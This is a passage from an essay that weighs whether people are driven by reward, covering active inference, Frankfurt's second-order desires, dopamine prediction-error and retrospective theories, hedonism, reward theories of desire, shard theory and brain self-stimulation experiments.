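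The best reply is that something must determine which patterns a person keeps, since children see far more behaviour than they copy. Leibo and colleagues don't specify the learning signal, though they suggest that the network could learn from errors in predicting what happens next. But a brain that learned only from prediction errors would learn its own bad habits too. Someone who had lost their temper at every family dinner would predict another outburst and so have one, however much they had suffered for the last.

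Leibo and colleagues avoid this result by letting encouragement and discouragement, including the pain of touching a hot coal, shape memory. They do not explain why a burn or a frown discourages people instead of only informing them. Innate reward is the obvious explanation. Even language models did not get all their abilities from prediction. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) note in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that reinforcement learning enabled these models to learn mathematical reasoning.

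Much of the theory could still be true if the reply is correct. Rewards might determine which patterns a child keeps, while the adult completes those patterns without comparing rewards. Leibo and colleagues deny that people need to maximise a reward now, and they also try to explain how people were shaped without a numerical reward. They make a much stronger case about adult conduct than about how people were shaped.

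### Acting to make expectations come true

Active inference is a theory that replaces reward with expectation. Its starting point is that a living thing can survive only in a narrow range of states. A fish is nearly always in water, so for a fish, being on land is very improbable. Information theory gives such an event a high "surprise", defined as

surprise = −ln p(state)

where p is the probability of finding the creature in that state. An animal can't calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate a related quantity called free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise, and try to keep that low. It can do so by changing its expectations or by changing what it senses. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can accept that the room is cold, or put on a jumper.

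The obvious objection is that an animal could avoid surprise by sitting in a dark room forever. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) answer that animals do something like this when they go to bed, but they can't stay there forever because they would become dehydrated, which is a surprising state for an animal.

They tested the theory on a standard problem in reinforcement learning. A car has to park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb directly. It must first move away from its goal, backing up the opposite hill to gain momentum. A reinforcement learner would normally get a reward at the top and work out the value of every position and speed that leads there.

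Friston and colleagues gave their agent no reward. They built a training world in which extra forces carried the car to the parking place. For 16 trials, the agent could not act while random pushes sent the car to different parts of the landscape. It learned to expect the movements it experienced. The researchers then removed the extra forces and let the agent act. It still expected the same movements and used the engine to produce them. It backed up the opposite hill, drove to the parking place and stayed there, even when a simulated wind pushed the car.

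This shows that an agent can reach a goal without receiving a reward. But Friston and colleagues chose the goal and designed a world that would teach the agent to expect it. They acknowledge that this world contains an implicit cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. They reply that only the experimenters had a desired state in mind. But the same is true of innate reward, since a baby who likes sweetness doesn't know what the liking is for.

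Active inference also has to stretch the word "expect" to cover wishes. A learner who has failed three driving tests may expect to fail the fourth and still try to pass, so the theory has to treat the wish to pass as another kind of expectation. According to *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability*, which compares the two approaches, agents in such models have built-in preferences that researchers call "beliefs", for example that they will be fed. If an agent firmly holds that belief even when there is no food, the belief is hard to distinguish from hunger.

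Keramati and Gutkin make the translation exact by proposing that drive and surprise are equivalent. They assume that the probability of a bodily state is proportional to e^(−D), where D is the drive. The sandwich that reduced the drive from 10 to 8 therefore moves the person into a state e², or about 7.4, times as probable, and the reward of 2 equals the fall in surprise.

Active inference and reward maximisation are not always interchangeable. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that the standard form of active inference can find the reward-maximising action when it plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further. A newer, recursive form can do so over any finite number of steps. An agent using the standard form might therefore choose differently from a reward maximiser when deciding whether to bake a cake, which brings a reward only at the third step.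 Researchers could in principle look for such differences in people.

Friston and colleagues deny both that people maximise reward now and that reward shaped them. In their theory, familiarity shapes people, and rewards are just states that an agent visits often. They suggest that punishments such as electric shocks work by being surprising. But a shock that came at noon every day would still hurt after it stopped being surprising. They could reply that animals are born expecting an undamaged body. In that case, natural selection has given each animal an innate standard of good and bad outcomes, which is most of what defenders of innate reward claim.

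### Judging one's own desires

People can also object to their own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. He imagines two addicts with equally strong cravings. One is content to be an addict, while the other hates the craving and wants not to act on it. Both take the drug, but only the unwilling addict is moved by a desire he wants to resist. Frankfurt thought that caring about which desires one acts on is essential to being a person, and he called a creature that doesn't care a "wanton".

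An agent with a single reward function looks like a wanton. It takes whichever option scores highest, and the score doesn't mark some desires as the agent's own and others as foreign to it. Conflict between desires is easy to add. Yoshida and colleagues, for example, describe a model in which separate learners, one for each bodily need, compete to control what the agent does. But the unwilling addict has two competing desires and also sides with one of them.

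People also adopt ends for reasons. Someone may read about how farmers raise chickens, decide that the birds' suffering matters and give up a food they have always enjoyed. If asked why, they will cite that suffering. An explanation that mentions only past rewards seems to leave out the consideration that changed their mind.

Amir and colleagues put goals first in a different way, arguing that for people and animals the goal determines which differences matter and so comes before both the set of possible states and the reward function. They take this idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things together when they serve the same purpose. Various objects count as cups, for example, because a thirsty person could drink from any of them.

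Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of experiences or, more exactly, of probability distributions over sequences of actions and observations. If you only want to get to the park, every route there counts as the same. If you also want coffee on the way, you distinguish routes that pass the café from those that don't, so the new goal has changed your picture of the world. The definition doesn't require a numerical reward, and they cite work suggesting that rewards cannot express every goal.

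This usefully corrects the idea that a brain first records neutral facts and then scores them, but it does not explain where goals come from. In one of their examples, a rat prefers paths that lead to food when hungry and to water when thirsty. Homeostatic reward explains this change. Rewards could still have shaped the rat's goals under their theory, which rules out only the need for a separate reward function to guide the rat now.

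The best reply to Frankfurt is that people may learn to judge their desires through reward. Parents praise children for resisting temptation. If Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, people can also enjoy thinking of themselves as someone others would admire. The unwilling addict's wish to be free of the craving would then be another learned value, strong enough to cause shame but not to stop the addict from taking the drug. Selection could also have favoured the capacity to judge desires, as it may have favoured caring about norms.

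That may well be how the capacity arose, but it doesn't follow that people use it to get reward. A child who learned arithmetic for gold stars can later find a mistake in a bill, and it is a mistake because the sum is wrong. Frankfurt denies that the strongest desire, or the most rewarding one, is always what the person really wants, and his argument is compatible with any history of rewards.

Someone who thinks people are reward-driven can still suspect that we find a reason convincing when those we admire would approve of it. The Russian dissenters gave up safety for what they thought was right, but they had one another's approval. It would be very hard to show that even someone who stood alone wasn't motivated by imagined approval, and the same is true of people who follow a norm in private.

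## Whether the brain carries a reward signal

Behaviour alone may never show whether imagined approval motivates a person who is alone, so some researchers look for reward inside the brain. Most of this work concerns dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release into other regions, especially the striatum. According to the main scientific theory, brief rises and falls in dopamine signal errors in the brain's predictions of reward, and the brain learns from those errors. This differs from popular writing, which often equates dopamine with pleasure.

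### The temporal-difference error

The temporal-difference error compares what a learner expected with what it now has reason to expect:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is the reward the learner just received, V(current) is the value of the state it is leaving, V(next) is the value of the state it is entering, and γ is the discount factor. A positive δ means things are going better than expected. As in Q-learning, the learner adds a fraction of δ to V(current).

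Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits a moment and gets juice worth 10. γ is 0.9, the fraction is one half, and all values start at zero. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the state before it keeps a value of about zero.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
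| 4 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| After long training | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, with no juice | 8.1 | 0 | −10 |

After the first trial, the wait has a value of 5. On the second trial, entering the wait therefore produces an error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the juice is only 5 better than expected. With more training, the error moves back to the light, the earliest sign that juice is coming.

The error is different from the reward signal, because the juice is worth 10 every time it arrives, even when the error has fallen to zero. If the theory is right, dopamine carries a quantity that the brain computes from a reward signal, so the reward signal itself must be somewhere else.

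The claim that dopamine neurons signal this error goes back to *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* by Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), which drew on earlier recordings from monkeys. According to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward*, the neurons at first did not respond to a light but fired faster when the monkey got juice. After training, they fired faster at the light instead. If no juice followed, their activity dipped. These are the patterns in the first row and the last two rows of the table.

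Recordings can't show that the bursts cause learning. To test this, researchers use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light from an implanted fibre. A review, *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025), describes one test. When one cue already predicts a reward, animals normally learn little about an added second cue, because the reward no longer produces a prediction error. When researchers stimulated the dopamine neurons, the animals did learn about the added cue. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, two cues predicted the same drink for monkeys, but only one also predicted stimulation, and the stimulation increased that cue's value.

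### Looking back from a reward to its cause

In a rival theory from Vijay Namboodiri, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the brain to search its memory for the cause. Namboodiri's example, in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, is someone who feels sick after eating at a new restaurant and can look back, suspect the restaurant and avoid it in future.

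The brain would then learn how often a cue came before a reward, and work out from this how often a reward follows the cue:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a mouse hears 60 tones in an hour and gets 30 drops of sugar water, 24 of them just after a tone. A tone therefore came just before 80% of the drops. There are half as many drops as tones, so the chance that a drop will follow any given tone is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

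To compare the theories, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, ran eleven tests on mice. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the error theory had its strongest support. In all eleven, the results fitted the retrospective theory better. Four of the tests give the flavour:

| What the researchers did | What the error theory predicted | What happened |
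|---|---|---|
| Gave untrained mice sugar water at random times | The dopamine response to sugar starts high and falls slightly | It grew with experience in every mouse |
| Lengthened the delay between a tone and sugar water from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the tone falls | It did not change significantly |
| Stopped giving sugar water after the tone | The response to the tone disappears as the mice stop licking | It continued well after they had stopped |
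| Suppressed dopamine between the second of two cues and the reward | The mice don't learn, and dopamine dips at the first cue | Every mouse learned, and dopamine rose at the first cue |

The second prediction follows from discounting, since the sugar water now comes longer after the tone. All these predictions depend on how a model divides the animal's experience into states, for example whether the gap between trials counts as a state with its own value. Jeong and colleagues tested the usual assumptions and concede that others might fit their data. The neuroscientist Joe Paton told The Transmitter that error models can explain most of these results, and that the tests fall far short of refuting the whole class. Namboodiri complains that researchers use different versions of the theory for different experiments, and that a theory is very hard to refute if they can always redefine its states.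 That is a fair complaint about any single change made to fit a result, but it is weaker when the theory's defenders make the next prediction themselves.

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for which the theories make different predictions. Mice learned that an odour, A, led to water 75% of the time. The researchers then doubled the number of rewards, giving one group the extra water without warning and another group the extra water after a new odour, C. Licking after A fell only in the group that got no warning, and the dopamine response to A fell much more in that group. In both groups, A came before half of all rewards, and the chance of water on trials without A was the same. A theory based on either of those figures should therefore predict the same change in both groups.

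The error theory can explain this. Unannounced water raises the value of waiting between trials, so odour A raises the expected value by less. When C announces the extra water, most of the extra value goes to C. This explanation works only if the model has a suitable representation of the time between trials. However, neural networks that Qian and colleagues trained on temporal-difference errors developed similar representations without anyone designing them.

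Naoshige Uchida, a Harvard neuroscientist who worked on that study, offers another defence in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* He describes an experiment that moved mice suddenly through a virtual corridor towards or away from a reward. If a mouse jumps from a place with a value of 5 to one with a value of 8, the error is 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2, although the mouse has received nothing. If it instead jumps back to a place with a value of 3, the error is −2.3. Dopamine rose and fell accordingly. Jeong and colleagues said their model reproduced these results, but Uchida ran their code and disagrees.

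The newest challenge concerns the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) paired a tone with sugar water about every minute for one group of mice and about every ten minutes for another. The first group needed 94 pairings to learn and the second about 9, so both took roughly an hour and a half. When only half the tones led to sugar water, which doubled the time between rewards, the mice needed about half as many rewards. Learning per reward rose in proportion to the time between rewards for gaps of 30 seconds to ten minutes, but with gaps of an hour, learning took 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3.

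Namboodiri's theory implies this rule because it holds that the brain updates its memory only when a reward arrives, so each update has to be larger if rewards are rare. None of the temporal-difference models that Burke and colleagues tried produced the rule, even when they scaled the learning rate by hand. For now, each theory explains some results that the other explains poorly.

### Errors about things with no value

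Dopamine also responds to surprises that involve no reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) first let rats learn that one neutral cue predicted another, then paired a cue with a reward. Dopamine release tracked the rats' prediction errors at both stages.

*The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) reviews evidence of this kind from rats and humans. The temporal-difference error is a single number for how much better or worse things went than predicted, so it can't represent the difference between an unexpected tone and an unexpected smell. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) suggests that groups of dopamine neurons can represent what the unexpected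 event was, even if no single neuron does.

Stimulation experiments also pose a difficulty for the view that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events followed which. If the stimulation had acted as a reward prediction error, the earlier cues should have gained value. The rats learned to link the cues to the specific events that followed, but the cues gained no value.

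*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine in the tail of the striatum signals errors in predicting the animal's own actions. This signal could strengthen a habit through repetition, whether or not the action is rewarded.

These findings matter for the view that people are not reward-driven. Leibo and colleagues suggested that the brain learns patterns from errors in predicting what comes next, and dopamine in these rats seems to carry such errors. But the same rats also showed errors about reward, so the evidence favours the idea that the brain learns from both kinds of error over the idea that it doesn't use reward.

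### Moving instead of learning

A burst of dopamine at a cue might also help the animal act now, rather than change what it does next time. Konstantin Bakhurin and colleagues held mice's heads still and measured the small forces the mice exerted when they pushed forwards or backwards. Some dopamine neurons fired before forward pushes and others before backward ones, whether or not a reward was predictable. Mice push differently when a reward is larger, unexpected or missing, so the researchers argue that changes in force can explain the firing patterns that others attribute to prediction errors.

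This is a serious objection to older recordings, because few measured such subtle movements. The stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease show that dopamine matters for movement. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* accepts that stimulating dopamine axons can start a resting mouse running, but notes that the effect varies from session to session and that stimulation often changes movement on only some trials. The review concludes that dopamine contributes more to learning than to rapid control of movement. Force also can't easily explain why stimulation during training makes animals learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

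Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that dopamine drives an animal's responses to a cue as well as teaching it about the cue.

Given such findings, Gershman, Assad and colleagues concede in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (2024) that the original theory is probably too simple. They argue that a broader idea of prediction error can explain why dopamine rises as an animal nears a reward, responds to sights and movements, and influences the choice of action. They accept that some other findings seem to need a fundamentally different explanation.

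### Replacing water with stimulation

A natural reward affects many parts of the brain, which makes it hard to find where an error signal comes from. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, avoided this problem by removing the natural reward. Mice smelled an odour, and on 75% of trials the researchers then stimulated dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens, at a strength matched to the effect of a drop of water.

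Over days of training, dopamine began to rise at the odour, to dip when the stimulation did not come, and to respond less to stimulation that the odour had predicted. The rise and the dip were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. D1 neurons, a type of neuron in the striatum, became more active after the odour and did not respond to the stimulation itself, as we would expect of neurons that carry value.

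The team then stimulated the D1 neurons directly in mice that had learned nothing about the task. Dopamine neurons fired in a burst when the stimulation began, stayed slightly below their normal rate while it was constant, and dipped when it ended. A circuit that only detected change would have returned to its normal rate during the constant stimulation. The temporal-difference formula, however, gives a negative error when the value is constant. With a value of 10 and a γ of 0.9, for example, the error at every step is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. From such responses, Campbell and colleagues estimated that γ in this circuit is about 0.53 per second.

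They also tested the idea with real water by silencing the region with a drug. Dopamine responses to predicted water rose sharply, but responses to unpredicted water didn't change. Without a prediction to subtract, dopamine neurons responded to the expected water as if it were unexpected.

This is the best evidence so far that the subtraction in the formula is built into the brain. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports reservations from other researchers. Namboodiri says the results don't completely rule out the retrospective theory, which also compares successive moments. Kauê Costa points out that the training changed the mice's facial movements, but that the team has not shown it changes their choices.

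### Evidence from people

Researchers can't insert light-sensitive proteins into healthy people's brains, so the human evidence is much less precise. Some of it comes from brain scans. In one experiment, a light signaled that a squirt of juice would come six seconds later. When the juice came at the wrong time, activity in the striatum changed. But the scans measured blood oxygen, and many processes besides dopamine affect it.

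Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and its treatment raises dopamine levels. In 2004, Michael Frank and colleagues asked patients to learn by trial and error which symbol in each pair was usually correct. Patients on medication learned better from being right, and patients off it learned better from being wrong. The error theory explains this well, since the drug would fill in the dips in dopamine that normally teach people what to avoid. But a pill changes dopamine for hours, so the study doesn't show that error signals lasting a fraction of a second teach people anything.

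Patients with Parkinson's disease are often awake while surgeons place electrodes to treat it, so researchers can record from their neurons during a task. In 2009, Kareem Zaghloul and colleagues recorded from neurons in the substantia nigra, which contains many dopamine neurons, while patients chose cards to win virtual money. The neurons fired more after unexpected wins than after unexpected losses, but showed no such difference when the patients expected the result.

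In 2016, Kenneth Kishida and colleagues measured dopamine itself in the striatum of 17 patients playing an investment game. Dopamine reflected the ordinary reward prediction error combined with how much better or worse the patient would have done with a different bet. A gain could therefore lower dopamine if a bigger bet would have won more. If this holds for other people, human reward errors depend partly on imagined alternatives. But all these patients had a disease of the dopamine system, and the samples were small.

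### From an error to a reward function

If researchers confirmed the error theory in people, something in the brain would have to supply r, because a learner whose values all start at zero learns nothing without it. This would be strong evidence against theories that try to explain how people are shaped without a reward term, such as that of Friston and colleagues. It would not show that adults try to maximise r, since the error only changes what the learner later expects and does.

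It also wouldn't show what computes r. Campbell and colleagues' experiment bypassed whatever normally makes water good for a thirsty mouse, and the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain sets a reward's value. Byrnes attributes much of this to the steering subsystem. But if a brain came to value generosity or tradition for its own sake, as Rigoli proposes, that value could enter the same formula. Dopamine recordings from a trained adult would look much the same in both cases.

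The number of reward terms is also uncertain. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) describes evidence that dopamine reflects a value that combines a reward's type, amount, probability and delay, which suggests a common scale. Kasdin and Duffy (2025) describe work on zebra finches that complicates this view. Dopamine rose after a bird sang a syllable better than predicted and fell when researchers distorted the sound the bird heard. The bird received no external reward, so its brain must compare the song with an internal standard.

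When a female answers a male finch's song, his dopamine neurons stop responding to water and his own singing and respond to her call instead, according to The Transmitter. This could come from one reward function whose weights change with the situation, or from several that are active at different times. In mice, dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats and not to rewards. Campbell and colleagues found the same kind of subtraction in three parts of the striatum, so the brain may have several similar learning systems that receive different inputs.

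Even a complete account of dopamine might leave out much of human motivation. Uchida says the Harvard team doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on temporal-difference errors, or even on dopamine. Another question is whether dopamine makes people want things without increasing how much they like them.

### Experiments that could separate the theories

The most useful experimental design adds dopamine only when an animal behaves in a certain way. Coddington and colleagues (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, used this design to test another theory, that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns. They stimulated dopamine neurons either only on trials when a mouse had licked in preparation for the reward or only on trials when it had not.

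If dopamine simply reinforces behaviour, extra dopamine after licking should make the mouse lick more in later trials. If it sets the learning rate, the mouse should lick less, because in Coddington and colleagues' model those trials bring mostly negative errors and the mouse would learn more from them. If dopamine only drives movement, licking should change during the stimulation and return to normal afterwards. The researchers concluded that dopamine sets the learning rate, but other groups need to repeat the test in more tasks and more parts of the striatum.

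Separating the error theory from the retrospective one is harder. One experiment could train mice with dopamine stimulation in place of water, as Campbell and colleagues did, and vary the time between pairings, as Burke and colleagues did. If a pulse of dopamine makes the brain look back for a cause, mice should learn about ten times as much per pulse when pairings come every ten minutes as when they come every minute. An error model with a fixed learning rate predicts a much smaller difference. The same mice could then jump through the virtual corridor, where any version of the error theory requires dopamine to follow the change in value. The two camps already disagree about what the retrospective model predicts there, so they would need to agree on the model's code before collecting the data.

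## Whether people want reward or the things it taught them to want

Suppose the baker's brain does compute a reward, and errors in predicting it have shaped the baker's tastes for thirty years. The baker might now care about the bread, the pleasure of baking, or even the reward signal itself. The inner alignment question, applied to a person, is whether someone trained by a reward ends up pursuing that reward.

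Hedonists hold that people ultimately want pleasure. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that wanting something is a state of the brain's reward system, so a baker wants good bread if their brain treats it as a reward. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argue that people want whatever past rewards reinforced them for pursuing, which is rarely the reward itself.

### Two versions of hedonism

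The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* defines psychological hedonism as the thesis that only pleasure and pain motivate us. It is a claim about motives, not about what is good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions include unconscious desires, so a person's sincere denial of such motives is weak evidence against them.

In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, Garson (2016) distinguishes inferential hedonism from reinforcement hedonism. Under inferential hedonism, people want anything other than pleasure only because they believe it will bring pleasure or prevent pain. A baker gives cake to a neighbour, for example, because the baker expects to feel good afterwards. Under reinforcement hedonism, the baker may want the neighbour's happiness for its own sake, but would stop wanting it if it had no connection with the baker's own pleasure. That pleasure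 can come from thought alone. In Garson's example, a monk can keep a desire for sex all his life because he enjoys thinking about it.

Only inferential hedonism conflicts with the idea that people care about others for their own sake. Reinforcement hedonism is about how desires survive. It is close to Turner and Pope's view, with pleasure as what strengthens desires. Garson notes that it would be hard to defend if pleasure and the strengthening of desires were separate effects of a common cause, such as dopamine.

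Neither version implies that people want the reward signal. People wanted to feel good long before anyone knew about dopamine. If pleasure and the reward signal are different in the brain, even someone who pursued only pleasure would be pursuing something other than the signal that trained them.

### Wanting as a state of the reward system

Many philosophers think that to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. As a counterexample, Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across. The man gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it, and it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on.

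Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), developed an alternative that Schroeder had proposed ten years earlier. They conclude that the brain's reward system causes the actions, feelings and thoughts that we associate with desire. On their theory, to want something for its own sake is for the brain to treat it as a reward, and a reward is anything that triggers reward learning. In one of their examples, an inexperienced dancer called Juan steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, then Juan wants the smile, or the approval behind it, rather than the signal itself. The signal is part of what makes the smile something he wants.

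Oddly, the theory implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires if it could represent things and learn in the right way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Schroeder's earlier book, *Three Faces of Desire*, objects to the word "reward". In ordinary speech, a reward is something earned or worked for, and it changes later behaviour because the person expects more of the same. In learning theory, a reward is only whatever drives the learning. Schroeder's argument requires the two to be the same, which the review doubts.

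In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) accepts the general approach but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the system. Pober imagines Marge, who finds the thought of frog legs disgusting but tries them to please her host and loves them. Homer remembers adoring a chocolate bar as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but it is far too sweet. Marge's brain responded to the frog legs as a reward and Homer's did not respond to the chocolate that way, so the original theory implies that Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer never wanted the chocolate. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that both were mistaken about what they wanted. For example, Marge may have wanted anything that tastes like chicken without knowing that frog legs do.

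Pober prefers to say that Homer wanted the chocolate and that Marge acquired a new desire. In the revised theory, to want something is to have a reward system that predicts it will be rewarding. In the temporal-difference formula, Arpaly and Schroeder locate desire in r, the reward received, while Pober locates it in V, the reward predicted. Pober's main argument is that a desire has to cause action before the person gets the thing, when only the prediction is available. Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it because predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false.

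Whether desires are in the reward function r or the learned value function V affects how we judge addiction. Pober, adapting work by the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, describes an addict's reward system as constantly predicting more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. If desires are in r, the error is in a low-level prediction, and Arpaly and Schroeder can argue that addicts are less responsible because their drug-taking doesn't come from what they really want. If desires are in V, the addict does want the drug, so that argument fails.

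### How a child comes to want sweets and friends

Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the "optimization target" of a trained agent, by which he meant that the agent doesn't usually aim at reward. He reasoned that a reward triggers credit assignment, the process by which a learner works out which recent thoughts and actions led to the reward and becomes more likely to repeat them in similar situations.

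A toddler knocks over a jar and finds a sweet in it. The taste produces a reward signal, and credit assignment strengthens what came just before, such as reaching out at the sight of the jar. The next time the toddler sees the jar, it reaches for it. One day the jar is behind a door. The toddler happens to remember it, goes through the door and gets another sweet, which strengthens the habit of looking for jars that are out of sight. Years later the child can plan, and the same learned tendency to seek sweets leads the child to suggest a walk that passes the sweet shop.

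A simple learning rule shows where the reward comes in. Give each option a strength s, and let the child choose between reaching for the jar and ignoring it with probability

p(reach) = e^s(reach) / (e^s(reach) + e^s(ignore))

If the child reaches and gets a reward r, the strength of reaching goes up by αr(1 − p), where α is the learning rate and p is the probability of reaching before the update. The strength of ignoring goes down by the same amount. Suppose α is 1, the sweet gives a reward of 2, and both strengths start at 0, so the child is equally likely to reach or not. After one sweet, the strengths are 1 and −1, and the probability of reaching is 88%. The reward appears in the rule that updates the strengths but not in the rule the child uses to choose.

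Pope and Turner built a theory of human values on this idea. They call the learned influences "shards", and each is active only in situations like those in which it formed. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, uses the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, so credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such occasions the person has a friendship shard, which inclines them to see friends across a wide range of situations.

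Turner uses this to explain why a person might refuse a device that stimulates their reward system directly. Someone who cares about their friends can foresee that using the device would make them care about it instead and neglect their friends, so their existing values give them a reason to refuse.

This is a good argument that a child won't come to want the reward signal itself. The toddler has no thoughts about reward signals, so credit assignment has none to strengthen. The argument is much weaker against hedonism, because the toddler does notice that sweets are pleasant. "That will taste nice" could easily be among the thoughts that lead to the jar. Turner accepts that most people have some desire for pleasure, and guesses that most would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry.

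The learning rule also matters. Turner's argument was mainly about methods that adjust actions directly, like the rule above. A Q-learning agent instead picks the action with the highest estimated future reward, and the dopamine evidence suggests that brains learn such estimates. But the estimates are attached to actions like eating or waiting, and the agent can use them without having a concept of reward.

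A later assessment, *Shard Theory* (2024), compares the theory with research on learning. The theory's emphasis on context resembles that of conditioning, but the theory leaves out top-down influences. For example, a donor who reads that a charity's director stole its money may immediately lose interest in the charity in every context, without ever having had a bad experience giving to it.

*Two Notions of a Goal* offers a compromise by distinguishing a "target state", which an agent pursues, such as eating ice cream, from a "success metric", the quantity by which it learns what to pursue. Turner is right that reward is usually not a target state. But people keep learning all their lives, and they have to weigh what they already like against the chance of finding something better. The essay argues that this requires a common measure of value, and that the learner therefore still optimises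 reward. This is a reasonable account of learning, but it doesn't follow that the person cares about the measure, since a student can learn from exam marks without caring about them.

### Pressing the lever

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for a brief pulse of current. When the electrode was in certain places, especially the septal area, the rats pressed hundreds of times an hour. In later experiments by other researchers, some hungry rats spent so much of their limited feeding time on such a lever that they began to starve.

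All three answers can account for these rats, even though the rats seem to want reward for its own sake. A hedonist can say that the current felt good. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that the rats' brains treated the stimulation as a reward. On Turner's account, the current strengthened pressing because it arrived just after each press, whether or not the rat had any idea of reward. The experiment does rule out the view that animals work only for things that meet a bodily need.

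Very few human cases are comparable. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a young man, called B-19, who had electrodes in his brain as part of an unethical attempt to change his sexual orientation. When he could operate the current himself, he did so more than a thousand times in three hours and protested when the staff disconnected him. He reported pleasure, but also a growing urge to do things, which the current never satisfied.

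In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode to treat chronic pain who stimulated herself all day. She neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn up the current. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, but soon demanded it back.

The woman's pleas are hard to explain if stimulation was the only thing she wanted. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, in that she had other values that conflicted with using the device but were too weak to stop her. Her case and B-19's show that direct stimulation can take over a person's behaviour once it has begun, but not that people wanted it all along, since neither patient had sought it out before first receiving it.

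### Wanting and liking

Berridge's research distinguishes liking a reward from wanting it. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, and Berridge uses these reactions to measure liking. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine made no effort to eat and would have starved without help. But when researchers put sugar water in their mouths, they licked their lips as usual, so they still liked it even though they had stopped wanting it.

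In Garson's summary, wanting depends on the dopamine pathway from the midbrain, and liking depends on other receptors, for opioids and for the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire uses such findings to assess the philosopher Carolyn Morillo's theory that pleasure is the release of dopamine in the reward system. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting on that system, so it is at most one cause of pleasure.

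Wanting without liking is the more important case for hedonism. Garson mentions Parkinson's patients who compulsively want more of the drug L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, although they don't greatly enjoy it and may know that they don't. These patients are awkward for inferential hedonism, since they seem to want the drug far more than their expected pleasure could justify, but they don't refute the theory. Garson reports, from correspondence with Berridge, that there is no well-documented case of a person strongly wanting something while expecting no pleasure from it at all.

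An experiment Mike Robinson and Berridge published in 2013 challenges more than one theory. They taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, a squirt of disgustingly salty water would follow. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt, which they had never experienced before. As soon as the lever appeared again, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although they hadn't yet tasted salt in this state.

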